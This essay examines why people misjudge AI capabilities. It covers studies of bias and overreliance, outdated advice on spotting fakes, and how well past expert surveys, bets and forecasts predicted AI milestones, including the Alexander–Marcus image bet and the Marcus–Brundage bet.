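One bad experience can lower people's opinion of AI in general. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), some participants worked with an accurate AI and others with a less accurate one. The second group was more inclined to believe that AI performs worse than the average human. The effect was small (d = 0.31). If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who had worked with the less accurate AI would have the lower opinion about 59% of the time.

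Those participants were reasoning sensibly from what they had seen. Such opinions become wrong when the AI changes and people don't revise them. Someone who gave up on image generators in 2023 because they drew hands badly has no particular reason to try again, and so never finds out that the hands have improved.

Existing opinions may also affect how people judge new work. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), Cun, Ren and colleagues had 129 people rate the reasoning in two unlabelled texts on the same topic, one by an AI and one by a person. About nine in ten correctly guessed which was the AI's, and on average they rated it lower. People who preferred one text tended to praise everything about it and criticise everything about the other. Cun and colleagues conclude that prior views of AI's reasoning influenced the ratings.

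That interpretation is plausible, but the experiment only weakly supports it. It used a single pair of texts, and the AI's may really have been worse. Participants gave their opinions of AI writing alongside their ratings, so a poor AI text could have caused the low opinions. Some of those who preferred the AI's text seem to have made the opposite mistake, praising it for citing relevant studies that the AI had made up.

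#### Outdated advice on spotting fakes

Advice such as "count the fingers" was useful when many generated pictures had deformed hands. Its value depends on how many fakes still have the fault. Suppose half of a set of pictures are fake, and real photographs never show the fault. If it appears in half of the fakes, then a picture without it has a 33% chance of being fake:

0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.33

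If only 5% of fakes have the fault, an image that passes the same check still has a 49% chance of being fake, barely below the 50% chance before checking. A person who learned the rule in 2023 may still feel reassured by five fingers, and so underestimate the generators whenever a good fake passes. There is little evidence on how many people still rely on such rules, though a low success rate with recent images would be consistent with many doing so.

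#### News about blunders and breakthroughs

Cun and colleagues cite research that people without first-hand experience of AI depend heavily on media accounts, which leave them with a broad but superficial understanding. In 2021, people told Ai2 that their main sources on AI were YouTube and social media. Surprising content spreads well on both, and a map that misnames every African country is more entertaining to share than any of the thousands of correct ones. As models become more reliable, each remaining failure becomes more surprising, so coverage of failures may decline more slowly than the failures themselves.

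People also overestimate AI, and Cun and colleagues blame exaggerated marketing for some of this. Even accurate news can leave people with outdated beliefs if they see only some of it. A reader who remembered Scientific American's August verdict on the Riemann hypothesis but missed the news in November would have been wrong about the most famous problem in mathematics, despite reading only reasonable reporting.

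### Crediting AI with too much

The same person can underrate the best models and trust the one on their phone too much. In a small multinational pilot study, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), people solved problems with the option of consulting AI and then judged their own answers. Among those who consulted it, the share who believed they were right exceeded the share who were right by 9.5 percentage points on the first problem, 12.8 on the second and 21.5 on the third. The gap was widest on the hardest of the three problems, where checking the answer would have been most useful. People are also overconfident without AI, so it may not account for the whole gap. On a fourth problem, 93.8% of those who used AI trusted its output.

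People may also misjudge when AI is worth using. On simple tasks, typing the question can take longer than working out the answer yourself, yet *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people overestimate the benefits of AI on these tasks and underestimate how often they use it. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of participants did so when given the task. More than 21% used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

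In a poll of 1,501 US adults in late May 2026, more than a quarter said that in the past week they had acted on an AI answer without checking it, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). About as many had used AI for medical information. The poll doesn't separate cases where acting on an unchecked answer is harmless, such as how long to boil an egg, from those where it is dangerous.

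### Underclaiming and overclaiming

Sharoff warns against both overclaiming, which means exaggerating what AI can do, and underclaiming, which means playing it down. Overclaiming creates unrealistic expectations, so people will use AI where it fails. The harm from underclaiming is less noticeable, because people miss places where AI would be useful. Sharoff's example is public deliberation, where AI might help citizens discuss a policy and reach better decisions.

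A single failure is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows a distinction from cognitive science between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. A model may fail a test of whether it understands that someone holds a mistaken belief only because it can't answer in the required format. It may still assign the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. Comparisons with people can also be unfair if the people get instructions and practice trials and the model gets neither.

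*Agentic Large Language Models* describes two opposite biases behind such misjudgements. One is anthropomorphism, or reading human qualities into a model's output too readily. The other resembles "anthropodenial", a term the primatologist Frans de Waal coined for the refusal to see human-like capacities in other animals. It leads people to dismiss a model's ability because it works in an unfamiliar way, or to demand a standard that people wouldn't meet either. However, competence that rarely shows in performance is no use to someone who needs a correct refund or dosage.

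Either error does practical harm when people act on it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to hand a task to AI based on a believed success rate, p̂, when the true rate is p. The worker relies on AI too much if p̂ is too high and too little if it is too low. The same idea applies to the client with a $500 freelance project. At the current best pass rate of 41.3%, trying an agent first saves the client money on average if the agent and the check together cost less than about $206.

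If the agent and the check cost $100, a client who still believes the 2025 pass rate of 2.5% will spend at most $12.50 on them, so the client hires a professional straight away and misses an average saving of about $106 per project. If they cost $300, a client who believes that agents pass 80% of the time will spend up to $400, so the client tries the agent and loses an average of about $94 per project.

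The two losses are similar in size, but the optimist is more likely to discover the mistake and adjust, because the failed projects and the bills are visible. The pessimist never sees the work that the agent would have done, and the loss doesn't appear in the accounts. If the optimist also stops checking, however, a pass rate of 41.3% means that nearly six in ten projects would go out below professional standard, which could cost far more than the fee. The pessimist avoids that risk, and *Delegation and Verification Under AI* likewise finds that low expectations can prevent harmful delegation as well as useful delegation.

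## What past solved tasks say about those still listed

If AI has overcome most of the failures that critics pointed out in the past, it may seem likely to overcome the current ones too. Scott Alexander set out this argument in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, which explains why he expected image models to learn to follow detailed descriptions. It goes roughly as follows:

1. A critic shows that a new model fails at some simple tasks, and argues that they require true intelligence.
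2. Within a few years, a bigger model of the same kind can do them.
3. The critic finds slightly harder tasks that the bigger model fails, and the cycle repeats.
4. The failures that critics name today will therefore probably disappear within a year or two.

Alexander's evidence came from Gary Marcus's tests of two language models. In January 2020, Marcus published prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly. For example, given a prompt in which someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 put the total at five. Alexander gave nine of these prompts to an advanced version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked it. He also tried a similar question for each prompt to check that OpenAI hadn't added the answers by hand. He gave the advanced version 4.5 points on six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

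Alexander wrote that each of Marcus's examples gets corrected in the next model, but by his own count, the newer model fixed only 9.5 to 11.5 of the 15. He also reworded some of the prompts it failed. In one, the speaker leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and the model had to complete the sentence "My keys are now". It put them in a purse, but it answered correctly when Alexander asked a direct question. He reasonably objected that the original wording suggests the keys have moved. Still, letting testers reword a prompt until it works increases the number of fixes they find.

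Alexander didn't claim that these fixes prove real intelligence. He pointed out that a new version of ELIZA could stop saying "Hello" in the middle of a conversation and still have nothing like a human mind.

### Which failures people list and remember

Critics usually test a model on tasks it seems like it should be able to do, because other failures, such as GPT-3's inability to fold laundry, would surprise nobody. Most published failures are therefore on tasks the model could almost do, and a better model is more likely to succeed at those than at a task chosen at random.

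Suppose a list has 80 near-misses and 20 distant tasks, and each new generation of models has an 80% chance of solving any given near-miss and a 10% chance of solving any given distant task. The next generation will solve about 66 of the 100. More than half of the remaining 34 are distant tasks, so the following generation will solve only about 43% of the 34, and the one after that about 22% of what is left. If critics add new near-misses after every release, the overall solve rate stays high and hides how slowly models solve the distant tasks.

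Memory can also distort the record, because people have more to say about a task that gets solved than about one that stays unsolved for another year. In 2022, a horse riding an astronaut was one of Marcus's best-known examples of what image models couldn't draw. In April 2026, Willison shared a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle.

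Unsolved problems also change as people restate them. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone wouldn't solve hallucinations and reasoning. A reader replied that models now handle his old examples perfectly well. Both could be right, because a general claim can remain true even after models succeed at every example originally used to support it. But nobody can test the claim if no particular success can count against it.

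### Bigger models or different ones

Alexander had predicted that OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and solved all of DALL-E 2's problems. DALL-E 3 came out in 2023, trained with a new kind of caption, and passed only two of the bet's five prompts. GPT-4o, which generated images inside a language model, passed all five. Alexander was right that the failures would disappear, but size alone didn't remove them.

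In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) similarly argues that more training doesn't necessarily make language models better but "boxing things in" does, and he gives the rapid improvement of coding assistants as an example. The cause of improvement matters for forecasting because a company can plan to train a model with ten times the computing power, but it can't schedule the invention of a new method.

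Bouchard (2025), in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, rejects this kind of extrapolation. Following the physicist David Deutsch, Bouchard compares extending a trend without a theory of its cause to believing in magic. The forecast also depends on which trend you extend. AI's general progress suggests rapid success, while the slow progress Bouchard sees on certain research problems would suggest a wait of centuries.

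Part of AI's progress comes from training with automatic checks, which makes a model more reliable at tasks it already does occasionally. An unsolved task is therefore a good candidate to be solved soon if a model sometimes succeeds at it and a program can recognise the successes. Past progress is much weaker evidence that a task will be solved if no model has ever done it and no program can check it.

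### Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027

After GPT-4o won the bet in 2025, Marcus predicted that people would easily find new counterexamples at the end of 2027, because he thinks the weakness is built into large language models. He had found half a dozen in under an hour, with errors even a teenager could see.

Those details suggest a fair test. At the end of 2027, a neutral tester could spend an hour writing new prompts for the best available model and run each one ten times. Marcus would be right if the model failed six simple prompts on most attempts and ordinary viewers agreed about the errors, and wrong if the tester found only rare or debatable errors.

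Marcus would probably pass such a test today, at least for images. GPT-Image-2.5 failed most of GenOlympiad's deliberately hard prompts, and its predecessor removed the wrong leg from a spider. But even if he clearly passed it in 2027, that wouldn't show that the limitations are inherent in language models, because developers might fix them in 2028. His explanation would gain more support if the same simple errors persisted through several changes of design.

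Manifold's *Will there be any simple text-based task that most humans can solve* is a stricter question about text. It resolves "yes" if, by the end of 2026, there is a known task that most people can do and no language model can. One commenter reported that ChatGPT had counted two s's in "Blessings", which has three. That doesn't settle the question, because another model might count correctly. A "no" is even harder to establish, because it requires a model that can do any task most people can, and testers can't try every such task.

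### Forecasts about the image bet

Forecasters expected Alexander to win much sooner than he did. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) showed a 90% forecast from 85 participants for a win in 2023 that satisfied Surge AI's Edwin Chen. It resolved "no", with Alexander one prompt short. Astral Codex Ten reports that prediction markets put the chance of a win in 2023 at 62%. Neither figure is a forecast for the bet's actual deadline, June 2025.

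A common way to mark a forecast is the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The 90% forecast scored 0.81 and the 62% forecast scored 0.38. One bad miss doesn't prove that the forecasters were overconfident, because events with a 90% chance should fail to happen one time in ten.

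Another market from the same year had a similar result. Manifold's *Midjourney can create correct text in images by 12/1/2023* (2023) was a bet on whether Midjourney would spell "Pizza" correctly on a neon sign in at least 10 of 20 pictures. In March, only one of 20 pictures would have counted as correct. The market resolved "no" in December, and a commenter called its history a good example of Manifold's bias towards AI.

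The judges who denied Alexander his early win made a better forecast. In January 2024, Surge AI was "still confident" that he would win by 2025. Most forecasters had expected the winning image generator in 2023, but it came out in March 2025, about 15 months after that year ended.

Vitor, who had said that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", lost as well. In a comment on Marcus's blog, he said he had realised soon after making the bet that counting only the best of ten pictures made the AI's job too easy. His loss shows that the five prompts didn't require human-level AI, though following every possible description still might.

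### Expert surveys, 2016 to 2023

In 2016, the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones, and in 2022 she repeated the questions with the same wording. The table gives the year by which the median expert thought each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached. The outcomes up to 2023 come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. The date for mathematics is based on this year's proofs.

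| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
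| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |

The 2016 experts showed no consistent bias. By Alexander's count, they dated six milestones too early and six too late. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives them an average Brier score of 0.21, only slightly better than answering 50% every time. It also finds that they would have scored worse if they had expected everything 1.5 times later (0.26) or sooner (0.29).

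The 2022 experts did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none after. AI had already reached some of them before the survey, including the poker milestone, which a program called Pluribus reached in 2019. Experts may have put these in the future because they assumed a survey wouldn't ask about things AI could already do. That can't explain their answers on five other milestones, which they expected to take between four and ten years but ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey.

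Alexander suspects that experts choose a delay that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. The two surveys were six years apart, but the typical forecast date moved only three years later. If the event comes one year after the second survey, someone who said "in about six years" both times will have been off by about one year in the first survey and five in the second.

The surveys were also poor guides to which task would be solved next. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the expected and actual order was only about 0.1 to 0.2. In 2016, experts expected AI to match the best people at folding laundry more than 40 years before it proved important theorems. AI has since proved such theorems, while Brooks wrote in January 2026 that progress on robot hands with fingers had been "very slow".

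Some of the grading is uncertain, because Alexander dates human-level speech transcription to 2022 in one table and lists it as unachieved in another. But the forecast for mathematics would not be good under any reasonable grading.

Experts revised their forecasts quickly after ChatGPT's release. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could achieve it within a year if it chose to. Most of the 32 tasks repeated from the 2022 survey received earlier dates. The forecast for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*.

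Only about 6% of the experts in the 2022 survey had also taken part in 2016, so changes in the results partly reflect different respondents. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a standing panel that avoids much of this problem. In its latest wave, the panel again answered a question from the summer of 2025.

### Ten forecasts for 2026

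Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a newer set of forecasts, made in January for the end of 2026. In each of five fields, the forecasts gave AI about an 80% chance of completing an easier task and about a 20% chance of completing a harder one. If those odds were right, AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by December.

By 13 August, AI had clearly solved two of the listed tasks. Claude had finished Pokémon games, and several AI systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, including on its hardest problem. AI could arguably also make a simple visual novel and produce mathematics worthy of a top journal. It was unclear whether AI could plan a child's birthday party, and it was still far from being able to plan a wedding for 100 guests.

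The blog concludes that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics furthest ahead. Its forecast for the journal paper had been only a 20% chance. The remaining doubt in August was whether AI could write up its results well enough to publish them. The blog also warns that its tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI. Its forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to work where the main difficulty is deciding what to do.

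### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, set out a broader bet on 30 December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027:

- follow the plot of a new film, and answer questions about it without inventions
- do the same with a new novel
- write biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without false statements
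- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- convert published proofs into a form that a computer can check
- write Pulitzer-quality books
- write Oscar-quality screenplays
- make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries

Brundage pays $20,000 to charity if he loses, and Marcus pays $2,000 if he loses, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even (20 ÷ 22). Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so AI has to succeed at one or more of the last three even if it does everything else. An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

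Marcus also predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* judges him correct. It marks several optimistic forecasts as false, including one that gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, but a later OpenAI model settled Navier–Stokes in September 2026, about nine months after the forecast's deadline.

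Formalizing proofs now looks within reach, since OpenAI's models converted their proof of the local smoothing conjecture into Lean in a day. The bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20, though the papers may rely only on mathematics that is in formal libraries or close to it. Bug-free code looks further away, because maintainers would reject about half of the best model's changes on FrontierCode.

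The judges' hardest decision may be whether this year's mathematics counts as a Nobel-quality discovery. Many of the October results came from a single prompt, so they meet the condition of little human involvement. But the judges would also have to accept that mathematics is a science and that a proof few people understand can be "paradigm-shifting".

The bet excludes physical tasks, partly because advances in hardware are hard to predict. Brundage could therefore win without any progress in robotics. An earlier list by Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

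### Rodney Brooks's scorecard

Brooks has a long public record of predictions about the physical world. On 1 January 2018, he published dated forecasts about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every year until 2050. Brooks (2023) counted 14 as accurate and one as too pessimistic, and marked the first as too optimistic.

In January 2026, he judged that his predictions had held up well but were a little too optimistic. He had expected that by 2025 there would be products that could converse without falling into repetitive patterns and remember long-term context. Language models could hold such conversations, but he thought they still lacked the memory. He had also hoped that by then a laboratory robot would be able to carry a parcel from a van into a house, but nobody had demonstrated one.

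Brooks often forecasts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast counts as accurate if the event happens in that year, 30 years later or never, so a high score mainly shows that progress wasn't faster than he expected. He also grades himself, and some grades depend on definitions. Driverless taxis now carry passengers, but people can intervene remotely, so he puts them in a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that look like the promised achievement but differ from it.

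In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) relaxed that definition and still concluded that 50 large US cities wouldn't have driverless taxis before 2028. He settled seven predictions early, which left 19. He also reported that no laboratory had shown a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. His record is a good reason to doubt short deadlines for robots in homes and on streets, but it is weak evidence about mathematics, which his list doesn't cover.

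### Six research problems from November 2025

Bouchard's list names six research problems instead of particular tasks: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Bouchard claimed that language models had made "no progress on any of these problems", and concluded that AI was very unlikely to become as capable as people within five to ten years.

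Hierarchical planning means dividing a goal into smaller goals, then dividing those again. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen. Agents now do a lot of this on computers. In June 2026, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, according to Planned Obsolescence. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 programming tasks that would take people more than eight hours. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim of no progress, although projects like the wedding remain too difficult.

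Reliability has improved less. Opus 4.6 solved only four of those 19 tasks consistently. Bouchard argues that some uses require success 99.999% of the time. By the rule of three, establishing that rate would take about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Li and colleagues' test of office work used 20 attempts per task.

The available evidence on continual learning mostly supports Bouchard. Models normally stop changing when their training ends, whereas people keep learning as they work. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models improve with experience. The first results suggest that they struggle to do so. A model can use what it has read or written earlier in a session, but Brooks thinks a lasting solution will need a separate memory of events and probably continuous updates to the model.

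Data efficiency is harder to judge. Bouchard's example is DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II from 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes each. It then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. By contrast, Planned Obsolescence suggests that Claude learned Pokémon with less computation than a ten-year-old's brain would use. On the blog's rough estimates, 50 hours of a child's thinking equals about 450 million tokens:

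(50 × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ÷ (4 × 10¹¹ operations per token) = 4.5 × 10⁸ tokens

But this counts only the computation during play. Claude had already trained on far more text than any child could read, probably including guides to Pokémon, so the comparison doesn't show that models need less data than before.

Learning from video has clearly advanced. Bouchard argued that predicting video pixel by pixel produces too many possibilities, and that there was no natural alternative. Current generators compress video before predicting it, and Genie 4 can continue a scene for two minutes as a user acts in it. Many of these systems aren't language models, so they don't strictly contradict Bouchard's claim. But they show more progress on the problem than the list implies, even though Seedance 2.5 still fails on more than half of PhyRubric's everyday events.

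Progress on generalisation varies most between fields. Bouchard points out that DeepMind's MuZero could play 57 Atari games but not a 58th. General-purpose models can now play Pokémon without special training, and they have proved theorems whose proofs can't have been in their training data. Yet a video generator that can show a screwdriver turning a screw often can't show a coin doing the same.

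Bouchard warns against reducing such problems to crude measurements too early. The warning is fair, since a model can pass a narrow test of planning and still plan badly elsewhere. But without an agreed standard, nobody can say when one of these problems has been solved.

### Keeping an impossibility list

Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about using AI, suggests that people and organisations keep an "impossibility list" of things that their own experiments show AI can't do but "can almost do", and try the list again whenever a new model comes out (quoted in Willison, 2024). His example in July 2024 was creating a satisfying puzzle or mystery for someone to solve.

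Such a list reflects its owner's work, and if it stays private, developers can't prepare for it as they can for a famous prompt. Because Mollick asks for tasks that models almost manage, the list should show improvements quickly, but it will make AI's progress look faster than it is on harder work. Adding a few tasks that models can't yet come close to doing would correct for this.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* describes a stricter version, in which a researcher tested AI on tasks from their job and forecast when it would succeed on the first try. One task was to recreate an interactive web page for an economic model. Claude Code made a working page, but it had too many factual errors and missing parts to be usable. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027.

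The record should include the exact prompt, the model, the date and what counts as a pass. Fixing the number of attempts in advance also helps. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, three attempts will all fail about a third of the time (0.7³), and the user may wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. Solved tasks should stay on the list with their dates, to show how many of the original tasks have been solved and how long the others have remained unsolved.
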